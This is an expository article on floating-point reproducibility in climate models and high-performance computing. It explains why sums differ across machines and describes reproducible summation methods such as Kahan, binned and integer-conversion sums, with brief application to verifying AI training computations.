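# Numerical reproducibility in climate modeling and high-performance computing, and its lessons for checking AI computations

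## Why the same program gives different numbers on different machines

A computation is numerically reproducible if it gives the same numbers each time it is run. Arithmetic with fractions, on which nearly all scientific software depends, often isn't reproducible, although whole-number arithmetic is almost by default. The same program with the same input can return slightly different numbers on two computers, or even on two runs on the same computer if it uses a graphics processor (GPU). The differences usually start around the sixteenth significant digit and are too small to notice for many purposes.

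Climate modelers notice these differences because they move programs of a million lines or more between supercomputers, and the atmosphere they simulate is chaotic, so a difference in the last digit soon turns into different weather. Together with numerical analysts, who study the errors of computer arithmetic, they have developed two responses: using arithmetic that returns identical bits on every machine, or accepting different bits and using statistics to decide whether the difference matters. Developers of AI systems now face the same choice, because a neural network consists largely of long sums, and checking a claimed AI computation by repeating it requires knowing how far two correct runs can differ.

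### Rounding, and why the order of a sum matters

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits, and an exponent that places the binary point. The common 64-bit format, called binary64 or double precision, has 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. The 32-bit format, called binary32 or single precision, has 24, or about 7 decimal digits. Most results need more digits than the format can hold, so the processor rounds them to the nearest floating-point number. The gap between adjacent floating-point numbers is called a ULP (unit in the last place), so a correctly rounded operation is off by at most half a ULP.

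Half a ULP sounds harmless. The trouble comes from doing it repeatedly, and decimals show it well enough. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, so that the next number above 1.00 is 1.01. Add 0.004 to 1.00. The exact answer is 1.004, which lies closer to 1.00 than to 1.01, and the computer stores 1.00. Adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Now add the two small numbers first. Their sum, 0.008, fits into the format exactly, and 1.00 + 0.008 = 1.008, which the computer rounds to 1.01. So

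(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01.

The computer rounded every addition correctly, so nothing has malfunctioned. Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the result can depend on how the terms are grouped. Wiesenberger, Einkemmer and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility, accuracy and performance of the Feltor code and library*, give an example in binary64: (−1 + 1) + 2⁻⁵³ returns 2⁻⁵³, but −1 + (1 + 2⁻⁵³) returns 0, because 2⁻⁵³ is half the gap between 1 and the next larger binary64 number, and 1 + 2⁻⁵³ rounds to 1.

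The size of the effect depends on the numbers being added. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) drew lists of random binary64 numbers from a normal distribution and summed each list before and after shuffling it. The two sums differed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for 100 numbers and by up to 4 × 10⁻¹³ for a million. Some of the built-in tests of CP2K, a quantum-mechanics program, allow differences of only 10⁻¹⁴ in quantities such as energy, so a change in the order of addition could be enough to make them fail.

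The relative error is much larger in sums where large terms cancel. Numerical analysts measure this sensitivity with the condition number κ = Σ|xᵢ| / |Σxᵢ|, the total size of the terms divided by the size of their sum. *Cost of Floating-Point Reproducibility*, a 2015 talk by Demmel, Nguyen and Ahrens, compared ordinary sums of a million terms with sums in much higher precision. For random numbers between 0 and 1, where κ is 1, the relative error was 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. For a million values of the sine function over one full period, the positive and negative terms cancel almost completely, so κ is about 10¹⁹, and the relative error was 1.0, meaning that no digit of the result was correct.

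### Where the differences come from

The most common cause of different results is a change in the order of a reduction, an operation that combines many numbers into one. To add up a quantity over a global grid, each processor of a supercomputer adds its own share, and the machine then combines the partial sums in a branching pattern called the reduction tree. Changing the number of processors changes the shares, and therefore how the additions are grouped. Other causes, according to Demmel and colleagues, include the shape of the tree, the number of values that a core adds at once and the order of the data. Intel's math library MKL has a reproducible mode, but it guarantees reproducibility only when the number of processors, the instruction set and the alignment of the data in memory are fixed. He and Ding write in *Using Accurate Arithmetics to Improve Numerical Reproducibility and Stability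 in Parallel Applications* that these global sums are the part of climate models most susceptible to rounding errors.

Results can differ between runs even when the number of processors stays the same. OpenMP, a standard for dividing a loop among several threads of a processor, does not specify the order in which the threads' results are combined. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran one such sum ten times and got five different values, all of which agreed in the first fifteen digits. When they forced the threads to take turns in a fixed order, all ten runs gave the same bits.

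On GPUs, the usual cause is atomic addition, in which thousands of threads each add a number to a shared total in one uninterruptible step. This takes a few lines of code and loses no number, but the threads arrive in whatever order the hardware schedules them, so the total can change from run to run. For sums made only of atomic additions on an NVIDIA V100, this variation did not follow a Gaussian distribution. The reason is unclear because NVIDIA does not disclose the details of its scheduler. A tolerance that assumes Gaussian noise may therefore be unreliable.

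Many processors can compute a×b + c with a single fused multiply-add (FMA) instruction, which rounds once, whereas separate multiply and add instructions round twice. With three decimal digits, take a = b = 1.01 and c = −1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. Separate instructions round it to 1.02, and the result is 0. FMA keeps the whole product until the end and returns 0.0001. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Gensyn about a language model whose training outsiders can replay step by step, describes the difference as one unit in the last place (ULP). That is fair for ordinary values, but when the product and c nearly cancel, as here, the two results may have no digits in common.

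Often the compiler, not the programmer, chooses which version runs. Wiesenberger and colleagues show that a compiler can translate the line `y = a*x + b*y` into two products and a sum, or into an FMA that combines the sum with either the first or the second product. These three translations can give slightly different results. Compilers may also reorder operations for speed, unless an option forbids it. A new compiler version or a higher optimization level can therefore change the bits of a result even when the machine stays the same. The developer guide of CESM, the Community Earth System Model of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), lists compiler versions and options, processor count, and number format as causes of rounding differences.

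Mathematical functions such as exp, sin and log are another source of differences. IEEE 754, the standard that nearly all processors follow, requires correct rounding for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root, so two conforming chips agree on each of these to the last bit. As *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains, the standard only recommends functions like exp, sin and log. It requires languages that offer them to round correctly, but nobody can enforce this, and C departs from it. Each library uses its own approximation formulas, so the last digits of their results differ. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025) reports worst errors between 0.51 and 3.84 units in the last place (ULP) for the single-precision functions of NumPy, the standard numerical package for Python. It also describes a neuroimaging case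 in which Glatard and colleagues traced differences between analyses to the version of the mathematical library.

Results can also differ by much more than a few ULPs. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* gives the example of the sine of 14885392687, a number chosen to lie very near a multiple of π. The sine unit of a Pentium 4 returned about 1.671 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the GNU library on a 64-bit PC returned about 1.480 × 10⁻¹⁰, a difference of 11.5%. To compute the sine of a large number, a program first subtracts multiples of 2π. A small error in that subtraction carries over to the result, where it is relatively large because the result is almost zero.

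Correctly rounded functions would remove this source of differences, but they are hard to write because the exact value of a function such as exp(x) can lie extremely close to the midpoint between two floating-point numbers. The program must then compute many extra digits to determine which way to round. *Correctly Rounded Functions For Vector Applications* (Anderson, Cornea and colleagues, 2026) presents fast versions of 19 such functions for Intel processors. On average, these ran at 0.42 times the speed of versions that may be off by one ULP. On a GPU with weak support for double precision, the three functions tested ran at roughly a fifth to a quarter of the speed. The next revision of IEEE 754, planned for 2029, might make correctly rounded functions compulsory.

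Machines also differ in how they handle very small numbers. Numbers closer to zero than a format's smallest normal number (about 10⁻³⁸ in binary32) are called subnormal. They have fewer significant digits and take longer to process on much hardware, so some chips treat them as exactly zero. Donaghy and colleagues found that Apple's GPUs do this, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA's GPUs keep subnormals by default. They removed the difference by flushing subnormals to zero on every machine, since that was the one behavior all of them could support.

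Unlike the causes above, different random number generators make results disagree completely from the first draw. A generator is a fixed recipe that turns a starting value, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random, and different systems use different recipes. *Randompack* (Jónasson, 2026) includes a table of default generators, in which the AI library PyTorch has two, the Mersenne Twister on ordinary processors and Philox on GPUs, so the same seed gives two unrelated sequences. On an NVIDIA GPU, the numbers can also depend on how the program split its work among threads. The remedy is a counter-based generator, which computes the number at position i directly from the seed and i. Even then, a classic method for turning uniform random numbers into normally distributed ones uses a logarithm, a sine and a cosine, so its results can again differ between mathematical libraries.

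### Four levels of sameness

People may mean different things when they call a program "reproducible". The table lists four levels of reproducibility, what may change between two runs at each level, and what each level requires.

| Level | What may change | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run determinism | Nothing: same machine, software and settings | A fixed order in every reduction, and so no unordered atomic additions |
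| Same bits on any number of processors | Processor count and division of the work | Sums whose result does not depend on how the machine splits them |
| Same bits on any machine | Chip, compiler and libraries as well | One convention for FMA, mathematical functions, subnormals and random numbers too |
| Statistical consistency | Anything, as long as a stated test cannot tell the results from the reference | A reference configuration, a measure of normal scatter and a test |

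Bitwise reproducibility covers the two middle rows, but the term means little without a statement of which changes it holds under. Real programs tend to fall between rows. Feltor, the plasma simulation code of Wiesenberger and colleagues, returns the same bits however the work is divided, but only with the same compiler and on a processor that has FMA. CESM is reproducible under fewer changes. Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015) state in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* that its developers expect identical bits on the same machine with the same processor count. The "deterministic mode" of most AI frameworks likewise offers only run-to-run determinism, although users easily mistake it for a broader guarantee.

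Unlike a bit-for-bit comparison, where two files either match or don't, statistical consistency depends on the test used. Two simulations that pass one test may later fail a more sensitive one.

### How chaos magnifies the last bit

In a chaotic system, rounding differences grow exponentially. The logistic map, a standard toy example, repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Two nearby starting values move apart by a factor of two per step on average. A difference of 2⁻⁵³ therefore becomes as large as the numbers themselves in about fifty steps, after which the two sequences are effectively unrelated.

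Wiesenberger and colleagues saw this in a simulation of plasma turbulence, which they ran twice with the same program, the same input and the same division of the work. The two electron densities were identical at first, but the relative difference between them grew to around 10% because the threads had added some numbers in a different order.

Baker and colleagues measured this growth in the simulated atmosphere by starting CESM runs that differed only by random changes of order 10⁻¹⁴ in the initial temperature field. In binary64, a temperature near 250 kelvin has a ULP of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Within a few hours of simulated time, the differences were as large as the errors in the estimates of the atmosphere's state from which weather forecasts start.

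Part of this speed comes from the model rather than the air. Climate models use parameterizations, formulas that stand in for clouds and other processes too small for the grid. In the version of CESM's atmosphere that Baker and colleagues studied, small changes in the input of these formulas produce large changes in the output. Differences also spread quickly across the grid. Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues (2018) found in *Seeding Chaos* that any difference between two runs of a weather model sends tiny changes through all of its variables at many times the speed of sound, too fast to be a physical signal. They suspect the cause is the numerical scheme, which computes each grid point from several neighbours. Ancell (2017) had earlier judged, in *The Effects of Numerical Noise on Perturbation Experiments*, that this noise is likely harmless where dry air motions dominate, but not in regions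 with moist convection or precipitation.

Rounding differences grow so quickly that they can hide mistakes made when moving a model to a new machine. In describing an early test for CESM's atmosphere model, NCAR warns that small coding or porting errors can disappear among the differences that rounding would have produced anyway. After a few simulated days, you can no longer tell by comparing the two weather maps whether they differ because of a harmless reordering of the arithmetic or a small bug.

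The climate, meaning long-run statistics such as average rainfall or how much temperatures vary from year to year, should survive. The ensemble test used by Baker and colleagues depends on this. They expect their perturbed runs to have the same statistical properties even though the weather in them differs completely. This expectation has decent support. *Climate Modelling in Low-Precision* (2021) cut the arithmetic of SPEEDY, a simplified model of the global atmosphere, from the usual 53 significant bits to 12 and found a negligible effect on its statistics.

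It is expected but has not been proved. *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013) cites a fear among climate researchers that slight changes in a calculation could push a model from one stable regime into another. In *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026) have since shown that finite precision can distort the statistics themselves. They followed every single-precision number between 0 and 1, more than a billion in all, through the logistic map. Rounding sometimes sends two different numbers to the same successor, after which their paths are identical. After 100 steps, fewer than a million of the numbers were still reachable. An ensemble that began with the right distribution had drifted measurably away from it after 381 steps. Adding bits did not always reduce the final error, which was about six times as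 large with 24 significant bits as with 23.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to climate models. A climate model has millions of variables, while these maps have only one, so it has vastly more possible states. Ah-Weng and Coveney suggest that this may be why low-precision climate runs have gone well so far. Still, the result means that agreement between long-run statistics needs checking.

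### Identical bits can be identically wrong

Two runs can agree exactly and both be wrong, so reproducibility does not guarantee correctness. A clear example is the doubling map, which Ah-Weng and Coveney also study. It multiplies a number by two and drops the whole-number part. In exact mathematics, almost every starting value produces an endless sequence spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, with an average of one half. A binary computer doubles the number without rounding error, because doubling only shifts the digits one place to the left, but it has finitely many digits to shift. Once they run out, the result is 0 and stays 0, which took at most 149 steps in their experiments. Every computer would return the same bits and the same wrong long-run average of 0.

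A program that always adds the million sine values in one fixed order gets the same total every time, but that total is still pure rounding error. Wiesenberger and colleagues made their plasma code bitwise reproducible, but they rejected the idea that its solution was now physically more reasonable than the old ones. The new sums were more accurate, but over a long run the turbulence amplifies whatever error remains, so the code now produces the same one of many equally good solutions every time.

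*Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* concludes that, because identical bits require extra computation, one should first ask whether a guarantee of accuracy would be enough. For many scientific questions, it would. Programmers also want identical bits so that they can check rewritten code. A developer who helps port the ocean model MOM6 to GPUs explains in the blog post *Bitwise reproducibility in ocean models* that if a rewritten routine returns exactly the old answers, he can tell that he has broken nothing without knowing any oceanography, and nobody has to argue about whether a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ is acceptable. He calls this a guarantee that the work is correct, but it shows only that the rewritten code behaves like the old code on the cases he ran. Any error in how the old code computed the tides in those cases would still be there.

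## Summation algorithms whose result does not depend on order

A programmer who wants to check rewritten code by comparing results bit for bit first has to make the sums reproducible. In a chaotic model, one total that changes with the number of processors soon changes everything else. The program can either add the numbers in the same order every time or use a method whose result does not depend on the order.

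### Fixing the order

The crudest way to fix the order is to have one processor do the whole sum. The others send it their numbers, and it adds them from first to last and sends back the total. He and Ding mention ocean models that worked this way. The result is always identical to the last bit, but one processor has to receive a message from each of the others, so the time grows with the number of processors. Hallberg and Adcroft (2014), in *An order-invariant real-to-integer conversion sum*, timed 24,000 sums of an array of 64,800 numbers on a Cray XT6 supercomputer. On 72 cores, all 24,000 ordinary sums together took about one second. They estimated from 240 sums that collecting the array on a single processor each time would have taken about 54 minutes. For 648 cores, they estimated three weeks, based on only 24 sums.

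A fixed tree spreads the work. For eight numbers it might be

((x₁ + x₂) + (x₃ + x₄)) + ((x₅ + x₆) + (x₇ + x₈)).

The grouping depends on where the numbers are in the array, not on which processor holds them, so two processors and eight processors get the same total. The tree takes hardly any extra memory, and the result is about as accurate as an ordinary sum. But a processor that holds x₂, x₃ and x₄ can't just add them up. It must either wait for x₁ or pass x₂ on. Demmel and colleagues list substantial communication overhead as a drawback of this method, and Hallberg and Adcroft add that some processors may sit idle or repeat each other's work. Summing the same numbers with a different tree can also give a result with different bits.

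CUB, NVIDIA's library of basic parallel routines for GPUs, now adds numbers in a fixed tree by default. It adds the numbers within each thread, then across small groups of threads, then across larger blocks, and finally adds the block totals in a separate step (NVIDIA, *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL*, 2026). The timing of the threads does not affect the grouping, so the same GPU returns the same bits every time. A different GPU model may return different bits because, according to NVIDIA's documentation of the routine, CUB can cut the data into tiles of different sizes on different architectures, which changes the tree.

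Intel's Conditional Numerical Reproducibility (CNR), the reproducible mode of the MKL library, also controls the order of the additions rather than making the sum independent of it. Normally MKL detects the processor at run time and picks a matching code path. In an example from Intel's *Floating Point Conditional Numerical Reproducibility on CPU and GPU*, a Pentium 4 may get a path built on the old SSE2 instructions, while a recent Xeon gets a newer one. Different paths can group the additions differently, so CNR keeps the path fixed. Besides the conditions mentioned in the first section, *Algorithms for Efficient Reproducible Floating Point Summation* (Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen, 2020) states that the calls must come from the same executable and the data must keep their order. NVIDIA's linear algebra library cuBLAS has the same limits.

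### Why extra digits are not enough

One way to make a sum depend less on order is to reduce the rounding error, which He and Ding tried for an ocean model. To compute the average height of the sea surface, the model summed 7,680 positive and negative numbers with magnitudes between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵. These nearly cancelled, to an exact total of 0.358. In binary64 a number near 10¹⁵ has a ULP of 0.125, so the rounding errors from a few additions can exceed the total. The program got 34.4 when it looped over the latitudes first and 0.67 when it looped over the longitudes first. On different numbers of processors, the result ranged from −100 to 100.

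One remedy they tested, William Kahan's method from 1965, uses a second variable to store what each addition rounds away, then adds it back at the next step. The three-digit computer from the first section got 1.00 when it added 0.004 to 1.00 twice. With Kahan's method, the first addition stores 1.00 and records an error of 0.004. The second adds 0.004 + 0.004 = 0.008 to 1.00 and stores 1.01, the same result as in the other order. On the sea surface data, Kahan's method gave 0.382 and 0.374 for the two orders that had given 34.4 and 0.67 without it.

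Double-double arithmetic represents each number as a pair of binary64 numbers, which together hold about 107 significant binary digits. It reproduced the exact sea surface total.

Such methods can add little running time. *Fast, good, and repeatable* (Neuman, Monroe and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of Kahan's sum that handles several numbers at once. On an Intel Skylake processor, it ran as fast as a plain loop and cut the error by five or six orders of magnitude, though not to zero. Los Alamos National Laboratory reported in 2013 that the 80-bit format of some processors also improves reproducibility, but it left some error. On other systems, the same declaration gives only 64 bits.

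The remaining error matters because it still depends on the order. Suppose a program adds with six digits and rounds the total to three at the end. If one order gives 1.00499 and another 1.00501, the rounded totals are 1.00 and 1.01. Extra digits bring the two totals closer together, so they fall on opposite sides of a rounding midpoint less often. But as long as some additions round, no number of extra digits can rule out a different result. Demmel and colleagues describe reproducibility as highly probable but "not certain".

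Double-double sums can also differ between runs more often than one would expect. For *Restoring Reproducibility to Lattice QCD*, Clark (2023) ran the same equation solver ten times on two GPUs, changing only the number of threads. The solver was for lattice quantum chromodynamics, which simulates quarks on a grid. The ten runs took nine different paths towards the solution with binary64 sums, six with double-double sums, and one with the binned sums described below. For a sum without much cancellation, two double-double totals should agree to around thirty decimal digits and almost never round to different binary64 numbers. Clark doesn't explain why there were still six paths, but heavy cancellation in some of the solver's sums could be part of the reason.

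He and Ding aimed only for runs that stay close to each other, and they considered identical results on different computers, processor counts or compiler versions impossible. But identical results are possible, at least for the sum itself.

### Keeping every bit

The long accumulator, which Ulrich Kulisch proposed, avoids rounding during a sum by keeping the running total in a row of binary digits long enough to hold any binary64 number exactly. The row starts at zero. For each number, the program uses the exponent to find the right place in the row, adds the significant digits there as a whole number, and carries to the left where needed. It rounds the total to a floating-point number only after all the numbers have been added. The order makes no difference to the result because adding whole numbers is associative.

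Kulisch's accumulator has 4,288 bits (536 bytes) because he also wanted to add up products of two binary64 numbers. Covering the exponent range and significant digits of these products takes 2 × (1022 + 1023 + 53) = 4,196 bits, and the other 92 leave room for carries. The exact sum is rounded only once, so the result is as accurate as the format allows, however badly the terms cancel.

Programmers long considered this impractical. Where a number goes depends on its exponent, so each addition touches a different piece of memory, and a processor's vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once, are of little help. *Fast Exact Summation Using Small and Large Superaccumulators* (Neal, 2015) presents two variants meant to make exact sums faster.

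The ExBLAS library avoids the long accumulator whenever it can. It relies on the fact that the rounding error of an addition is itself a floating-point number, which the processor can compute exactly. The procedure for this is called TwoSum:

r = a + b, z = r − a, s = (a − (r − z)) + (b − z).

Every operation here is ordinary rounded arithmetic. On the three-digit computer, a = 1.00 and b = 0.004 give r = 1.00, z = 0 and s = 0.004, so s is exactly what the addition lost. *A Reproducible Accurate Summation Algorithm for High-Performance Computing*, by Collange, Defour and colleagues, describes an algorithm that keeps a short list of floating-point numbers for each thread. It adds each new number to the first entry, the error from that addition to the second, and so on down the list. Any error left after the last entry goes into the thread's own long accumulator. At the end of the sum, the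 program empties the lists into the long accumulators, merges the accumulators and rounds once.

The speed of this method depends on the data. A list of p entries can hold a sum exactly if the largest and smallest magnitudes differ by a factor of less than 2⁵³ᵖ. Collange and colleagues report that, for large sums with ranges of up to 90 orders of magnitude, the method takes no longer than ordinary summation on Intel processors and on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, because ordinary summation leaves part of the arithmetic units unused.

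*Reproducible and Accurate Matrix Multiplication* (Iakymchuk, Defour and colleagues, 2016) reports that CNR, which fixes the order of summation, made MKL's sums of large arrays 85 to 93% slower. ExBLAS returned the correctly rounded sum about as fast as MKL without CNR. According to *Reproducibility of Parallel Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient in Hybrid Programming Environments* (2020), the machine was the Mesu cluster at the Sorbonne. These are the ExBLAS developers' own tests, however, and they favor large arrays. For matrix multiplication, Iakymchuk and colleagues report that CNR made MKL three to four times slower, whereas Ahrens and colleagues give a factor of two as the maximum slowdown.

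ExBLAS does much worse on matrix multiplication. Every entry of the product is a separate sum, and if each had its own long accumulator, the result matrix would take up to 76 times as much memory. Iakymchuk and colleagues therefore reuse a small set of accumulators for one group of entries after another. Even so, *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a slowdown of up to 16 times compared with ordinary matrix multiplication.

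### Converting to integers

Most sums don't need the whole range of binary64. Hallberg and Adcroft, who work on ocean models, split each number into a few integers, add the integers separately, and convert the total back. The numbers 1.26, 0.347 and 0.0482 show how this works if each integer holds two decimal digits:

| Number | Ones | Hundredths | Ten-thousandths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 1 | 26 | 0 |
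| 0.347 | 0 | 34 | 70 |
| 0.0482 | 0 | 4 | 82 |
| Column totals | 1 | 64 | 152 |
| After the carry | 1 | 65 | 52 |

The total, 1.6552, is exact. Nothing carries between columns until the end, so processors can add their shares in any order and send only the column totals.

In the actual method, a number r becomes N integers aᵢ of 64 bits each, with

r = Σ aᵢ · 2^((i − N/2)·M), where i runs from 0 to N − 1.

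M is the number of binary digits that each integer initially holds. One bit is for the sign, and the remaining 63 − M leave room for carries. With M = 46, 17 bits remain, so the program can add 131,071 numbers to a column before it has to carry to avoid a possible overflow. A larger M stores more digits but requires more frequent carries and lowers the number of processors whose totals can be added directly in one sum.

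Six integers, or 48 bytes, cover magnitudes from about 10⁻⁴² to 10⁴¹, a range that includes the masses of both an electron and the sun in kilograms. A binary64 number smaller than about 10⁻²⁶ loses some of its last digits in the conversion. The sum is then no longer exact, but it is still reproducible because every machine drops the same digits. Covering nearly the full range of binary64 would take 44 integers. He and Ding had also tried a fixed-point sum, which gave the exact total for their sea surface data but required knowing the largest and smallest magnitudes in advance. They gave it up as too inconvenient for large programs.

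The final conversion to floating point could still make the result depend on order. Different orders can produce different integers for the same total. For example, the columns 1, 65, 52 and 2, −35, 52 both stand for 1.6552, but they could round differently when converted. Hallberg and Adcroft prevent this by first rewriting the total so that all its integers have the same sign.

The integers also help check whether a model conserves mass. The total mass of salt in a simulated ocean, for example, should stay constant if no salt enters or leaves. A program that compares two floating-point totals can't detect a leak smaller than their rounding error. It can avoid this problem by subtracting the integer totals first and converting only the difference to floating point. In idealized tests, this lowered the apparent leak of water or salt by up to three orders of magnitude, to 1 part in 10¹⁸, without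 changing the simulation itself.

The ocean model MOM6 contains this sum, and the climate model E3SM has a related one by Patrick Worley. The Mesh Oriented datABase has a C++ version of Worley's sum, *IntegerReprosum.hpp*, which is meant to give identical bits for any number of processes and any division of the grid.

### Rounding first and adding afterwards

James Demmel and Hong Diep Nguyen proposed a different method in 2013. It does all the rounding before the additions, so the additions are exact.

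The same three numbers rounded to hundredths are 1.26, 0.35 and 0.05. These are whole numbers of hundredths, so they add up to 1.66 in any order. The exact total is 1.6552, and the difference comes from the rounding. A second "bin" can collect the remainders (each original number minus its rounded value), which are 0, −0.003 and −0.0018. They add up to −0.0048, again in any order, and 1.66 − 0.0048 = 1.6552.

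The choice of step size, such as hundredths, cannot depend on which number comes first, or the order would matter again. Demmel and Nguyen at first based it on the largest number in the list, which took one pass through the data to find that number and another to add. Their later method, which the ReproBLAS library implements, uses bins at fixed places. In decimal, one bin could hold multiples of 0.01 up to a few units, the next above it multiples of 10, and the next below it multiples of 0.00001. The program keeps only the highest few nonempty bins.

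Suppose the program keeps two bins, and 4,320 arrives after the other three numbers. The program opens the bin for multiples of 10, adds 4,320 to it, and discards the lowest bin, which holds −0.0048. The total is 4,320 + 1.66 = 4,321.66, compared with an exact answer of 4,321.6552. If 4,320 had come first, the lowest bin would never have opened, and the total would be the same. As Ahrens and colleagues put it, the method computes a well-defined approximation of the sum exactly.

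For binary64, they recommend bins 40 binary digits wide (W = 40) and keep three of them (K = 3). Each bin takes two floating-point numbers, one for the running total and one for carries, so the accumulator is six numbers, or 48 bytes. That is the same size as six of Hallberg and Adcroft's integers and about a tenth the size of Kulisch's accumulator. The accumulator can take in 2⁶⁴ numbers before the carries could overflow. In binary32, where the bins are 13 digits wide, the limit is 2³³. Two accumulators can be added together, so each processor fills its own and the machine merges them in a tree of any shape.

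The rounding takes little extra computation because an ordinary addition does it. A computer with five significant digits, for example, might start a bin at 150.00 instead of 0. Adding 0.347 gives 150.347, which the computer stores as 150.35. Subtracting 150.00 shows that exactly 0.35 went into the bin. As long as the running total stays between 100 and 1,000, its last digit stands for hundredths, so every addition rounds the new number to hundredths. When the total drifts too far from its starting point, the program moves it back and records the change in the carry.

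Rounding ties can make the result depend on order, because the amount added can vary with what the bin already holds. If the bin holds 150.00, adding 0.345 gives 150.345, exactly halfway between two five-digit numbers. The usual rule picks the one with an even last digit, 150.34, so 0.34 goes into the bin. If the bin holds 150.01, the same rule rounds 150.355 to 150.36, so 0.35 goes in. To prevent this, Ahrens and colleagues set the last binary digit of each number to 1 before this addition, which makes an exact tie impossible.

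With the recommended settings, the error of a sum of n numbers is less than about

n · 2⁻⁸⁰ · max|xᵢ| + 7 · 2⁻⁵³ · |Σxᵢ|.

The binned sum's error has two parts. The first comes from the discarded bins, and for a million numbers it is less than 10⁻¹⁸ times the largest of them. The second is a few ULPs of the result. Ordinary summation can have an error of n · 2⁻⁵³ · Σ|xᵢ|, which is far larger when the terms cancel. In the test with a million sine values, where the ordinary sum had no correct digit, Demmel and colleagues got a relative error of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ with the binned sum.

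But accuracy depends heavily on the number of bins. *Reproducible Floating-Point Aggregation in RDBMSs* (2018), which applies the method to database totals, warns that with one bin, as little as one significant binary digit may survive. With two bins, accuracy was comparable to ordinary summation, and with more it was much higher. Ahrens and colleagues require at least two.

### What the sums cost

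A binned sum takes about nine floating-point operations and three bit operations per number, compared with one addition for an ordinary sum. Hallberg and Adcroft's conversion needs 2N multiplications, N subtractions and N integer additions. Measured slowdowns vary widely, although these counts suggest that reproducible sums should be roughly ten times slower.

| Method | Machine and date | Cost compared with the ordinary operation |
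|---|---|---|
| Integer conversion, N = 3 | Cray XT6, published 2014 | About 10.5 times the time on 72 cores, 2.2 times on 648 |
| Integer conversion, N = 6 | Cray XT6, published 2014 | About 21 times the time on 72 cores, 3.5 times on 648 |
| ReproBLAS, work within one processor | Demmel and colleagues, 2015 | About 8 times the time |
| Intel CNR, large sums | Mesu cluster, published 2016 | 85–93% slower |
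| ExBLAS, matrix multiplication | GPUs, published 2016 | Up to 16 times the time |
| Binned sum, three bins | NVIDIA Quadro GV100, 2023 | 3% more time for large arrays |
| Binned sum in CUB, three bins | NVIDIA H200, 2026 | 20–30% more time for large arrays |

The spread arises mainly because an ordinary sum leaves the processor waiting for memory. The processor does only one addition for each number it fetches, and fetching takes longer than adding. It can do extra arithmetic while it waits, and on Clark's GPU this filled almost all of the waiting time once the code had been adapted to how a GPU stores its working data. On a supercomputer, processors also wait for the network. In Hallberg and Adcroft's test with 648 cores, each core had only 100 numbers to add, and most of the time went into combining the cores' totals, which takes about as long with integers as with floating-point numbers.

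The 20 to 30% overhead in CUB is the most useful figure for anyone considering this method today, since it comes from a vendor's library on a recent GPU. CUB offers the binned sum as a third setting, "gpu_to_gpu", alongside the fixed tree and a faster mode that doesn't guarantee reproducibility. So far the setting exists only for reductions. The reason the overhead is so much larger than Clark's 3% is unclear. The H200 reads its memory several times faster than the GV100, so it may have less idle time in which to do the extra arithmetic, but the two programs also differ.

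Even a tenfold slowdown in summation may not matter to a whole application. Hallberg and Adcroft point out that a coupled climate model computes relatively few global sums, and that their method's effect on its total running time is almost undetectable. *Reproducibility of Parallel Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient in Hybrid Programming Environments* cites overheads of under 2% on 16 cores and 8% on 512 for reproducible and accurate summation.

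Matrix multiplication is hard to make reproducible without slowing it down. It uses each number many times after fetching it, so the arithmetic units are already busy and every extra operation adds time. Demmel and colleagues suggested a compromise in which the program cuts the data into blocks of a fixed size, sums each block with the fastest ordinary routine, and uses the reproducible method only to combine the blocks. The result is then reproducible only if the contents of each block and the order within it stay fixed, and it is no more accurate than an ordinary sum. Another library, OzBLAS by Mukunoki and Ogita, builds reproducible matrix products from the chip vendor's fast routines instead of replacing them.

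### Exact sums in short formats

Short number formats make exact sums much easier. Ahrens and colleagues did not define bins for the 16-bit format binary16, because its range fits into 40 binary digits. A binary64 variable has 53 digits of precision, so it can hold the sum of at least 2¹³ such numbers without rounding.

Rhyner and colleagues use this for MXFP4, a 4-bit format for training neural networks. Each block of 32 numbers shares a scale, which is a power of two, and each number is the scale times 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. Every number is therefore a whole multiple of half its scale, and the products in a matrix multiplication are whole multiples of some small unit. The GPU adds these products in binary32, which has 24 significant binary digits. If the absolute values of the products add up to less than 2²⁴ units, every partial sum fits into 24 digits, so the GPU never rounds,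 whatever the order. In the same way, a three-digit computer can add whole numbers exactly while the total stays below 1,000.

On ordinary training text, this was true of 99.2% of the matrix results. Their method, CertiSum, tries to prove it by computing a quick upper bound. If the bound is low enough, CertiSum keeps the GPU's own result. Otherwise it computes the sum again exactly. For some parts of the training, where the bound would rarely be low enough, it uses the slower exact routines from the start. In a test of 200 training steps with a language model of 8 billion parameters, an AMD MI350X and an NVIDIA GB200 produced the same bits. On the MI350X, the guarantee made each training step 11.8 to 60.5% longer for larger inputs and up to 77.3% longer for smaller ones. This is a substantial slowdown for a large training run, but far less than the factor of 16 for ExBLAS.

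### Where the guarantee ends

All of these methods guarantee the same total for the same summands. If two machines compute different summands, for example because their mathematical libraries return different values of exp(x), the totals will differ. Ahrens and colleagues explicitly exclude programs that move to a machine with a different compiler, floating-point rules or mathematical library.

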